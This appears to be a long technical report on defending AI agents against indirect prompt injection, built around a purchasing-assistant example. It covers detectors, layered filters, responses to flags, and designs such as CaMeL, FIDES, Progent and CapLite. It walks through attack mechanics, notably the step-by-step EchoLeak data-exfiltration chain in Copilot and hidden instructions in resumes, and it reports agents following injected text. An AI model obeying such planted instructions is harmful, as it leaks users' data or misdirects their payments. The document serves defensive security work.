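| Assumed, 0.1% | 1,000 | 822 | 9,990 | 7.6% | 0.08% |
| Hidden instructions in resumes | 700 | 575 | 9,993 | 5.4% | 0.06% |
| Injections on web pages | 8 | 7 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |

The last column is optimistic, because a stricter threshold would usually lower the detection rate as well.

Neither measured rate is a good estimate for supplier emails. One covers job applicants, who have an obvious reason to influence the screening, and the other counts only known phrases on web pages that an agent may never visit. The rate can also change quickly. Google searched several versions of a similar archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

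Much of the text that mentions or addresses AI agents is also harmless. In Google's search, most of the initial matches were articles and research about prompt injection. Andrews (2026) reports in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* that a scan of 217 million web responses found 7,959 sites whose headers contained text aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, sells security for AI agents, so it had no obvious reason to understate the number of attempts.

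A simple keyword rule did well on this measure. Khodayari and colleagues searched the archive for 3,963 phrases, which matched 20,350 pages. They confirmed injections in 9,676 of these, almost half, even though injections were extremely rare. Hardly any ordinary page contains one of the phrases, so the false positive rate was only about 9 per million, far lower than Liu's tests could measure. But nobody knows how many injections the phrases missed. Another set of keyword rules, tested by Shire and Kim, raised no false alarms on ordinary text, but it detected only 3.5% of attacks and flagged 23% of harmless texts about security and similar topics.

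### Three detectors on real resumes

Zhang and colleagues also measured what general detectors do at a realistic rate, using 10,000 resumes of which 100 contained injections.

| Detector | Injected resumes flagged, of 100 | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, a prompted judge | 7 | 58.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 5 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

Prompt Guard flagged only 11 resumes, which a recruiter could have checked in a few minutes, but it missed 95 injections. It missed them mostly because the hidden text rarely contained an instruction, and a text classifier can't distinguish a hidden list of skills from a visible one. DataSentinel found most of the injected resumes only because it flagged nearly every resume, including over 90% of the harmless ones.

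### What a detector adds to a model that resists

A detected injection would not necessarily have done any harm. If the agent's model would have ignored it anyway, the flag prevented nothing.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, 0.2% of ordinary instruction injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 without the detector. If injections were as common in tool outputs as hidden instructions are in resumes, a million outputs would include 700 injections, of which about 1.4 would succeed. The detector would prevent about one of these and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. With an older model on which 30% of injections succeed, it would prevent about 173 and raise the same number of false alarms.

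Whether that is worth it depends on the costs. Suppose a successful attack costs the company $10,000 and each false alarm costs $2 of somebody's time. Both numbers are invented. False alarms then cost about $20,000. The detector saves about $11,500 with the resistant model and $1.7 million with the older one. The break-even false positive rate is approximately

*f* = *psd* × (cost of an attack) / (cost of a false alarm)

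For the resistant model, this gives 0.58%. A detector like Horizon-Labs or Prompt Guard 2, which flagged 0% to 0.7% of harmless outputs at its default threshold, could therefore be worth using even with a model that resists most injections. ProtectAI v2, at 30.1%, would cost about $600,000 in false alarms. Adaptive attacks change this calculation because they make the model fail more often and the detector catch fewer injections.

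The benefit of filtering also depends on what the agent does. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded even without safeguards, so a filter could not have lowered the success rate. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

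With newer models, a filter has fewer successful attacks to prevent, at least against the attacks in these tests. According to The Decoder, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, without the extra safeguards the company uses in production. However, it also reports that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

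The company should therefore run its test attacks against the agent with and without the detector, and attribute only the difference to the detector. It should measure the harm from false positives the same way. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues that the share of measured harm caused by the guardrail can vary. Liu, for instance, counts every flagged task as stopped, but an agent would have failed some of them anyway.

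### Damage from fixed rules on the same scale

Fixed rules also produce false positives, but these are easy to overlook because the task usually continues. If a sanitizer deletes a price from a harmless product page, nobody gets a warning. The company can measure these errors by applying the rule to the same saved outputs and counting how many change. It then has the agent do the tasks with both the original and changed outputs to find the tasks that succeed only with the original.

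How much false positives interfere with an agent's task matters more than how often they occur. In Nakibly and Babo's study of GitHub, 3.4% of items contained hidden text, and 43 items turned out to be attacks. A rule that deleted all hidden text would have changed about 113,000 items for every attack it removed. Its false positive rate of about 3.4% would be higher than Horizon-Labs's, but most of the deletions would not affect an agent's task. By contrast, stripping delimiters reduced utility by 10 to 17 points in Choi and colleagues' tests.

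Zhang and colleagues used four fixed rules to look for hidden text in resumes, such as tiny letters or text close in color to the background. The rules flagged about 2% of the files, and roughly half of those contained real injections. The false alarms included decorative text, fragments of watermarks and unusual headers or footers, and removing these would matter little to a recruiter. The rules took about a second per file and found the hidden skills that text classifiers couldn't distinguish from visible ones.

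With invented numbers, a test of 1,000 purchasing tasks with 4,000 harmless outputs might look like this:

| Filter | Outputs flagged or changed, of 4,000 | Tasks lost, of 1,000 | What happens to those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 20 | 18 | They stop and wait for a person |
| Deleting comments and hidden elements | 900 | 4 | The assistant can't find a product's dimensions |
| NFKC normalization | 60 | 3 | The assistant orders the wrong quantity |

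The normalization rule loses the fewest tasks here but may cost the most, because the assistant places three wrong orders without warning. The company should therefore compare every amount, date and account number before and after cleaning, and review each change by hand. It also needs a sample large enough to catch such rare errors. In a test of only 40 tasks, one changed result moves benign utility by 2.5 points, so a loss of three or four tasks in 1,000 would probably not show up.

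## Combining the filters and acting on a flag

Testing fixed rules and a detector separately doesn't show how they will perform together, because one filter can change the text that the next one receives, and both can miss the same attack. *DefenseComposer* tested 13 defenses on AgentDojo, alone and in ordered combinations of up to four. With no defense, the agent completed 80% of 40 ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One combination of four defenses stopped every attack in the main test, but the agent completed only 5% of the tasks. With a combination of two, which marked untrusted content and limited the available tools, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of the tasks.

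The researchers found that, of the 38 tasks that failed with the four defenses in place, 30 failed because of how the defenses interacted. Testing each defense alone would not have revealed these failures.

### The order of the steps

For the purchasing assistant, a combined pipeline could treat each tool output like this:

1. Clean the content by fixed rules: decode it, parse it into fields and visible text, then delete banned characters and normalize.
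2. Check the fields against the allowlists and the company's records.
3. Run the detector on the remaining text.
4. Add the developer's own labels and put the result in the agent context.

Cleaning comes first because every later check should examine the characters that the agent will read. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again, so a system that judged the encoded version harmless should still check the decoded one.

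The allowlists need the parser's results. A program that searches a raw email for a registered address may find it in the body, where anyone can write it, instead of in the sender field. The allowlists also need normalized text, because otherwise a supplier's name with an accent may not match the register.

The detector runs after the allowlists mainly to save time. If a third of the company's 300 daily emails come from unlisted senders, the detector has only 200 to score and can't raise false alarms about the rest. Lin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent's tool calls. Their system first checks permissions with fixed code, so it never runs a model on a call it would refuse anyway.

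Labels go on last because other filters may damage or react to them. In one *DefenseComposer* task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. A cleaning filter ignored texts shorter than eight characters, but another defense had already added marks to the title, which made it long enough to clean. The filter then deleted "Help" as an instruction, and the agent wrote "me". When the cleaning filter ran first, the agent copied the title correctly. The marks also changed a file's identifier to one that didn't exist, so labels should go around a document's text and leave identifiers unchanged.

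### Giving the detector the agent's text

The detector's score applies only to the text it received. If the program cleans an email after scoring it, deleting a comment can join two halves of a sentence that were apart when the detector scored the email. If the detector receives only the beginning of a long document and the agent receives all of it, nothing has checked the rest. A simple safeguard is to compare a fingerprint of the scored text with a fingerprint of the text going into the context, before adding any labels.

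Scoring the raw version also causes false alarms, as Liu found with the markup in README files. But a detector that receives only clean text can't warn the company about an instruction in a hidden comment, because cleaning has already removed it. The company could score the deleted parts separately and use the result only to alert its security staff.

### The arithmetic of two filters

"Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. Suppose the program stops an output if either of two filters flags it. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of injected outputs that the filters miss, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false positive rates. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

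- Misses: *m*₁*m*₂
- False positives: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂

When both false positive rates are low, the last term is tiny, so the combined false positive rate is close to their sum. The combined miss rate is the product of the two miss rates only if the filters fail independently. At the other extreme, where one filter misses everything the other does, the combined miss rate is the lower of the two.

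In this invented example, filter A misses 20% of injected outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, while filter B misses 30% and flags 2%. In both combined columns, the two filters' false alarms are independent of each other.

| | A alone | B alone | Both, independent misses | Both, fully shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected outputs missed, of 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 60 | 200 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, of 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 298 | 298 |

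Adding B to A causes another 198 false alarms. It also stops another 140 injected outputs if the two filters' misses are independent, but none if B misses everything that A misses.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured where real filters fall between these extremes. The filters checked an agent's proposed actions rather than incoming content, and the test included 560 actions they should have blocked.

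| Pair | Miss rates alone | Predicted if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a prompted judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two prompted judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The judges shared far more of their misses with each other than with the rules, and using judges from different companies had no clear advantage. This supports pairing a detector with fixed rules instead of a second detector. But the rules and the judge shared only seven misses, too few for Yang to establish that they fail independently. The rules also weren't written for cloud services, and they missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about them. A filter that weak adds little even if its errors are independent.

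Improving one filter doesn't necessarily improve the pair. When Yang added more rules, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The company should therefore run both filters on the same injected outputs and count the ones that get past both.

An attacker who knows about both filters will look for inputs that get past both. Yang's test had no such attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used adaptive attacks against chatbot defenses. Yang reports that the correlations between those defenses' failures ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. In *DefenseComposer*, attacks written for a specific combination of defenses succeeded 8% of the time against both the two-defense and four-defense combinations, while fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. The four-defense combination also left the agent nearly useless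 for ordinary tasks.

Some pipelines stop an output only if both filters flag it. Lin and colleagues search for known attack phrases first and, by default, send only the matches to a model, so the model runs less often. In the example above, requiring both filters to flag an output would cut false alarms to about two in 10,000, but it would miss 440 of the 1,000 injected outputs, because an attack gets through if either filter misses it. Munirathinam's keyword rules flagged one of 60 mostly reworded attacks, so a model placed behind them would never have received the other 59. Lin and colleagues also offer a setting that sends everything to the model, which requires running it more often.

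### What to do with a flagged output

A flag doesn't block content by itself. Microsoft tells developers who use Prompt Shields that their application must block the flagged prompt or take another defensive action. The main options have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How it can fail in a real attack | How an outsider could block work |
|---|---|---|---|
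| Drop the whole output | The agent loses everything in it, such as a price list | The agent looks for the same information elsewhere and finds another injection | Put suspicious text in a review, so the assistant can't read the product page |
| Remove the passage | The agent works from an incomplete text | The filter deletes the wrong sentence or only part of the attack | Get a genuine sentence deleted along with the planted one |
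| Ask the user | Somebody's time | The user approves out of habit | Send so many suspicious emails that the buyer can't keep up |
| Continue with fewer permissions | The assistant can't finish tasks that need a payment | The agent still gives the buyer false information | Cause repeated flags, so the permissions never come back |

The last column matters because attackers can cause false alarms on purpose. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that they can trigger a safeguard's false positives to block other people's legitimate requests. An agent is especially exposed because strangers can add to the content it reads.

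Dropping flagged text is the easiest response to get right, as long as the program drops only what one person wrote. If the filter flags a review, the program should withhold that review and keep the rest of the page, so a rival seller can't hide a product by commenting on it. The program should also replace the withheld text with a fixed notice, such as "One email from Norland Paper withheld", because otherwise the assistant may tell the buyer that Norland didn't write.

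Removing only the suspicious passage is hard to do reliably. Dhouib and colleagues note that a tool output may legitimately tell the agent to enter a confirmation code, and a filter that removes every instruction would remove that too. In *DefenseComposer*, two cleaning filters deleted details that the agent needed for an invitation, and changing the filters' order didn't restore them. In another task, the program could apply a filter's edits only where they matched the original text exactly. The match failed 14 times, 10 of them because of trailing spaces. A developer has to decide whether the program should keep the original text when a match fails, including the attack, or drop all of it.

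Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* says that checking risky actions with the user is the last line of defense. The question should be about the action, and fixed code should fill in the details from the company's records, as in "Pay $1,260.00 to Norland Paper's account on file?" A buyer can answer that more easily than "Is this email an attack?" The company also needs somebody available to answer. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals to a person counted as catches, and 9.8% when they didn't.

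Reducing the agent's permissions lets harmless work continue. Lin and colleagues' system saves the agent's state at intervals. When it concludes that an injection caused a tool call, it returns to a saved state, restricts the tools and restores them after a period without incidents. Going back helps because flagged text left in the context can still affect later steps, but it can't undo everything, such as an email the agent has already sent. The restriction should apply only to the affected task, so that one outsider can't disable payments for the whole company.

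The purchasing assistant could combine several of these responses. If the detector flags an email from Norland, the program withholds it, turns off payments for that task, lets the assistant finish whatever doesn't depend on the email, and asks the buyer to read the original. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the buyer's time and delays one payment.

### When a filter crashes or times out

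A filter can also fail to return a verdict. The filter "fails open" if the program then admits the content, and "fails closed" if the program withholds it. An attacker who can crash the filter, for instance with an enormous attachment, gets content past it if it fails open and can stop the agent's work if it fails closed.

For content that could lead to a payment, failing closed is clearly better, because a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one. The program can limit the disruption by refusing oversized files before they reach the filter, setting a time limit, retrying once and then holding only the affected output. A judge that returns neither "yes" nor "no" has also failed, and the program shouldn't treat a missing "yes" as a "no".

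Held outputs add to the false positive rate. If a detector flags 1% of harmless outputs and tasks average 3.5 outputs, it stops about 3.5% of tasks. If it also times out on another 0.5% of outputs and those are held, it stops about 5.2%.

A service can replace the judge model without an error message. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but the service supplied Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model name recorded with each call. A company that uses an outside service for its judge should log the model name and repeat its tests when the name changes, because a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

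### EchoLeak: a detector and two link rules

The best-known failure of a combined defense occurred in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and their company's documents. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. An outsider could use it to obtain confidential data by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the sequence from public information:

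1. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions passed the email, which read like ordinary business mail.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material, and the model followed the outsider's text and put confidential data into a web address in its answer.
3. A fixed rule was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognize every way of writing a link and left this one in.
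4. The employee's app tried to load the address automatically as an image, so the leak required no click.
5. The browser loaded images only from an allowlist of domains. However, a Microsoft service on that list would fetch other addresses on request, and the data could leave through it.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) blames the detector's miss partly on a shortage of realistic training data. Aim sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but Microsoft's email contest later showed a similar weakness in text classifiers.

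The detector and the link rules failed for unrelated reasons. The researchers could study each barrier and find a way past it before moving on to the next. Multiplying the filters' miss rates predicts how often an attack gets through when the attacker ignores the filters, but not when the attacker works through them one at a time.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw's public record, CVE-2025-32711, followed on June 11. According to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and the record lists no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the kind of link involved, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. The pipeline therefore has a fixed rule at the start as well as the ones at the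 end. Microsoft says that when it receives a report of this kind of flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to block the whole class of leak.

In 2026, the security company Varonis found a related flaw in Copilot, called SearchLeak. Copilot's sanitizer for answers started only after the browser had begun to load an image. The image request could again leave through a listed service, this time Bing's image search. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known misuse, according to The Next Web. A filter on an agent's answers has to finish before the app displays any part of them.

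### Fixed checks on what the agent sends

Fixed output rules failed in both Copilot cases, but one did very well in an experiment by Deep, Emmons and colleagues (*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, 2026). They put three secrets, such as an access token, into the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model tried to extract them in rounds of 10 attacks, adjusting its approach after each round. The attacker was the system's user, not an outsider adding text to content that an agent reads.

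The experiment covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. The table shows when seven of the configurations first reached a leak score of 0.9, where 1 means full disclosure.

| Defense | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Input filter: keyword rules and a prompted classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | 247 |
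| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | Not reached in 500 |
| All of these combined | Not reached in 500 |

The input filter combined fixed rules with a model, and it failed earliest. The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing parts of the developer's instructions. Deep and colleagues repeated the last two tests until they had run 15,000 attacks in all, and found no leaks.

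This result is weaker than it looks, because Deep and colleagues detected leaks with an exact text search, the same method the filter used to block them. A reply that paraphrased or encoded a secret would have passed the filter and counted as safe, a limitation they acknowledge. They also don't report how many harmless replies the filter blocked. Their company, Swept AI, sells tests of such defenses.

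The ninth configuration combined every defense except the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst score was 0.1, below the 0.3 that a single complete secret would have scored. The input and prompt defenses had each failed almost completely on their own, so combining them evidently helped against this attacker.

The output filter's task was easier than that of Copilot's link rules, because a developer can list three secrets in full and search for them, but can't as easily list every way to write a link or everything a trusted service might do with a request. The purchasing company could similarly search outgoing emails for its bank account numbers, as long as nobody writes the numbers in another form. The check wouldn't stop a payment to a thief's account, because that payment needn't contain any of the company's secrets.

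## Designing an agent that does not depend on the filter

An input filter can miss a fraudulent email, and an output filter can miss the payment that results. The company can still limit the damage by restricting which payments the purchasing assistant can make. This approach assumes that some injected text will reach the model.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so a fixed system caps the refunds. OpenAI also describes an attack as needing both a source (a way to influence the agent, such as an email) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as a payment). Filters screen what comes through the source, while the designs below restrict the sink or the path to it.

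### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so all six of their patterns limit what the agent can do. The table applies them to the purchasing assistant.

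| Pattern | How the assistant would use it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the content, because no model reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any email | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice | Get the wrong file counted as an invoice |
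| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the emails | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, which ordinary code then runs | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The program deletes the buyer's request, which may include pasted text, before the model words its answer | Influence the first lookup |

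A fixed plan gives only partial protection, because an attacker may still be able to misuse the tools in it. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant that can only find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public drive.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, gives the planning model placeholders instead of untrusted text. A second model reads the text. If it extracts an address from an email, the planning model receives only a name for that address, such as `$VAR`. The planning model can then call the email tool with `$VAR`, and ordinary code fills in the address when the tool runs. However, the address could still be the attacker's.

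### One payment in a CaMeL-style design

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addresses this with rules about where values come from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as combining the dual-model pattern, which protects the choice of actions, with labels called capabilities, which protect the data those actions use.

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to pay Norland Paper's latest invoice if the amount matches the order. A planning model that has read only this request could write a program like this:

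```
email = latest_email(sender="Norland Paper", topic="invoice")
bill  = extract(email.body, fields=["number", "amount"])
order = unpaid_order(supplier="Norland Paper")

if bill.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account=account_on_file("Norland Paper"),
        amount=order.amount,
        reference=bill.number)
else:
    ask_buyer("The invoice does not match the order.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line:

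1. It fetches the email and labels the body as outside data.
2. It gives the body to a second model that has no tools. That model returns the number INV-004417 and the amount $1,260.00. Both values get the "outside" label, because they came from the email.
3. It looks up Norland's unpaid order in the company's database. The order's amount is also $1,260.00, with the label "company".
4. It compares the two amounts and finds that they match.
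5. Before paying, it checks a policy that the company wrote for the payment tool. The account and the amount must come from company records, but the reference may come from outside. The labels satisfy the policy, so the payment goes through.

The email might also contain an instruction to pay a different account. The planning model would never read it. The second model might follow the instruction, but it can return only a number and an amount, and a false amount would fail the comparison. If the planning model had mistakenly written a program that took the account from the email, the policy in step 5 would have stopped the payment.

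The email can still affect whether the payment happens, because the comparison uses the amount in the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. It could do little harm here, since any payment goes to Norland's real account for an amount the company ordered. CaMeL's strict mode would treat everything inside the "if" as influenced by the email, so this policy would refuse even a genuine invoice. That helps explain why, in Choi and colleagues' tests, strict mode stopped every data injection but finished so few ordinary tasks.

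*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also notes two known gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter can leave a value labeled as trusted when the value depends on an untrusted condition, and its retries after a failure can leak information. *CaMeLoT* points out that each of CaMeL's policy checks covers a single tool call, so the company can't easily require that every payment eventually leads to a receipt for the buyer.

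CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. CaMeL's developers obtained these results, which Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

### Labels for trust and for readers

CaMeL's planning model writes its program before any untrusted content arrives. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time.

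Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One shows whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the program combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its readers are the people who could read both:

readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For example, Norland and a rival supplier may each read only their own price quote, but the purchasing department may read both. Only the department may read a comparison of the two.

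Two rules then apply to tool calls. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. It may send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

With these rules alone, an agent that read a supplier's email could not make any payments afterwards, because its context would contain untrusted text. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable. The agent can pass the variable to a tool or ask a second model about it without reading the text. The label also records the type of answer, so a company can allow a yes-or-no answer from an email to influence a payment but block free text.

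Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By the researchers' count, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules on. AgentDojo's scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after inspecting them. The same rules stopped every attack on an ordinary agent, but reduced utility more. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed, with an unweighted average.

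| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Hiding text in variables recovered about 8 of the 42 points lost by applying the rules. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points, because o1 was better at using the variables.

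No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company can't do the same, because it doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The confidentiality guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn something confidential from which tools the agent calls.

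### Permissions on tool calls

Adopting CaMeL or FIDES means rebuilding the agent or replacing its planner. Progent, from Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, fits between an existing agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the Norland request, the rules might be:

- Allow an email search if the sender is Norland Paper.
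- Allow an order lookup if the supplier is Norland Paper.
- Allow a payment if the payee is Norland Paper.

If injected text gets the agent to forward the buyer's inbox to a stranger, the call matches no rule and Progent blocks it.

A language model writes these rules from the buyer's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A proposed change could itself result from an injection, so fixed code checks it. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

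*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The new policy may not allow anything that the old one didn't, unless the change is approved. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, checks this. For instance, after the agent looks up the order, the model might limit the payment to $1,260.00, which only narrows the policy. Adding a new payee would expand the policy and need approval. On AgentDojo, 6% of the updates were expansions.

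With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the program approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well GPT-4o writes policies but provide little evidence about the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

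Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. If the buyer asks for the best printer paper under $50, a seller's text might lead the agent to buy an inferior product, and the policy would still allow it.

### Small models and CapLite

In both CaMeL and Progent, fixed code enforces what the agent's own model writes, including any mistakes. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well small models do this writing. Small models matter because companies can run them cheaply on their own computers. The study used 15 open models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and the largest with 35 billion.

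It also included two related designs. IPIGuard has the model plan a network of tool calls in advance, and DRIFT has it write a plan and a checklist of arguments. The attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones.

| Design | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
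| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL usually failed more safely. When a model wrote a faulty program, nothing ran, so both the task and the attack failed. One model produced no working program in 68% of its runs.

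Larger models were no more reliable at writing defenses. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, apparently because the larger models were more likely to follow injections and the policies they wrote didn't offset this. The pattern may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger and trained to resist injections.

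CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, doesn't let the model write any rules. It works in four steps:

1. Fixed code classifies each tool from its description. Tools that send, pay or delete count as writes. Arguments that determine whom or what a write affects, such as a recipient or an amount, count as authority values.
2. The model reads only the user's request and commits to a list of writes, leaving blanks for values it has to look up. Nothing can add to this list later.
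3. The model looks up information with read-only tools and fills the blanks by choosing among values that code has extracted.
4. Before each write, fixed code checks that every authority value appears in the user's request. If one doesn't, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

None of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, as expected from the design, because the check in step 4 doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Removing that check let 106 of 7,432 attacks through on eight of the models. Allowing the model to add writes after reading content let 53 through.

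The guarantee doesn't cover dates, the wording of messages or the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues left out 20 attack cases per model in which the attacker only wanted to get a sentence into the agent's answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against those.

CapLite's utility under attack was 29.0%, slightly higher than CaMeL's 27.2% but 21 points below an undefended agent's. In 43% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks, the model's list omitted a write that the task needed. The test also counted every request for confirmation as a failure, and these requests made up 8% to 12% of the failures. The Norland payment would have been one of them, because the buyer named the supplier but not the amount. In practice, the buyer could confirm the $1,260.00.

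### Lost flexibility

The most obvious objection to these designs is that they make agents less useful. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 13.3% of ordinary tasks with Progent and none with CaMeL. That model is from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

A better model won't help when the user wants untrusted content to trigger an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to read an email and, if it requests a meeting, add it to the calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but the user may start approving everything out of habit. FIDES had a similar problem with banking tasks that told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and it blocked many of them, as its rules require.

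How much an agent can plan before it reads untrusted content depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data, so it loses little by planning ahead. The purchasing assistant's job is even narrower, so its developers could write the invoice program once, test it, and use the model only to recognize when a buyer wants to pay an invoice. A research assistant that follows leads from page to page couldn't set its steps in advance.

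### The work of writing policies and labels

Somebody also has to write the policies, and policies written for one set of tools may not work with others. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its comparisons, partly because CaMeL's policies were specific to a benchmark.

Progent reduces this work by having a model write the policies, and CapLite by deriving them from tool descriptions. CapLite automatically classified 74 tools as read or write, and a separate review by a language model agreed in every case. CapLite was less accurate for arguments, as the reviewing model labeled 17 of them sensitive, mostly dates and times, that CapLite's rules had put in less protected categories. An attacker might therefore be able to change when the purchasing assistant schedules a payment, though not whom it pays.

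Labels are also easy to get wrong, for example on the sellers' product names in the company's order database. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign labels. They also note that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, though this would block more legitimate work.

### The June 2026 warning

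In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned mainly that researchers had tested these designs almost entirely on fixed sets of attacks. Detectors had also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks. The abstract of the June paper overstates this concern, because Progent's developers had run their own adaptive attacks, as the paper's main text acknowledges. Those attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

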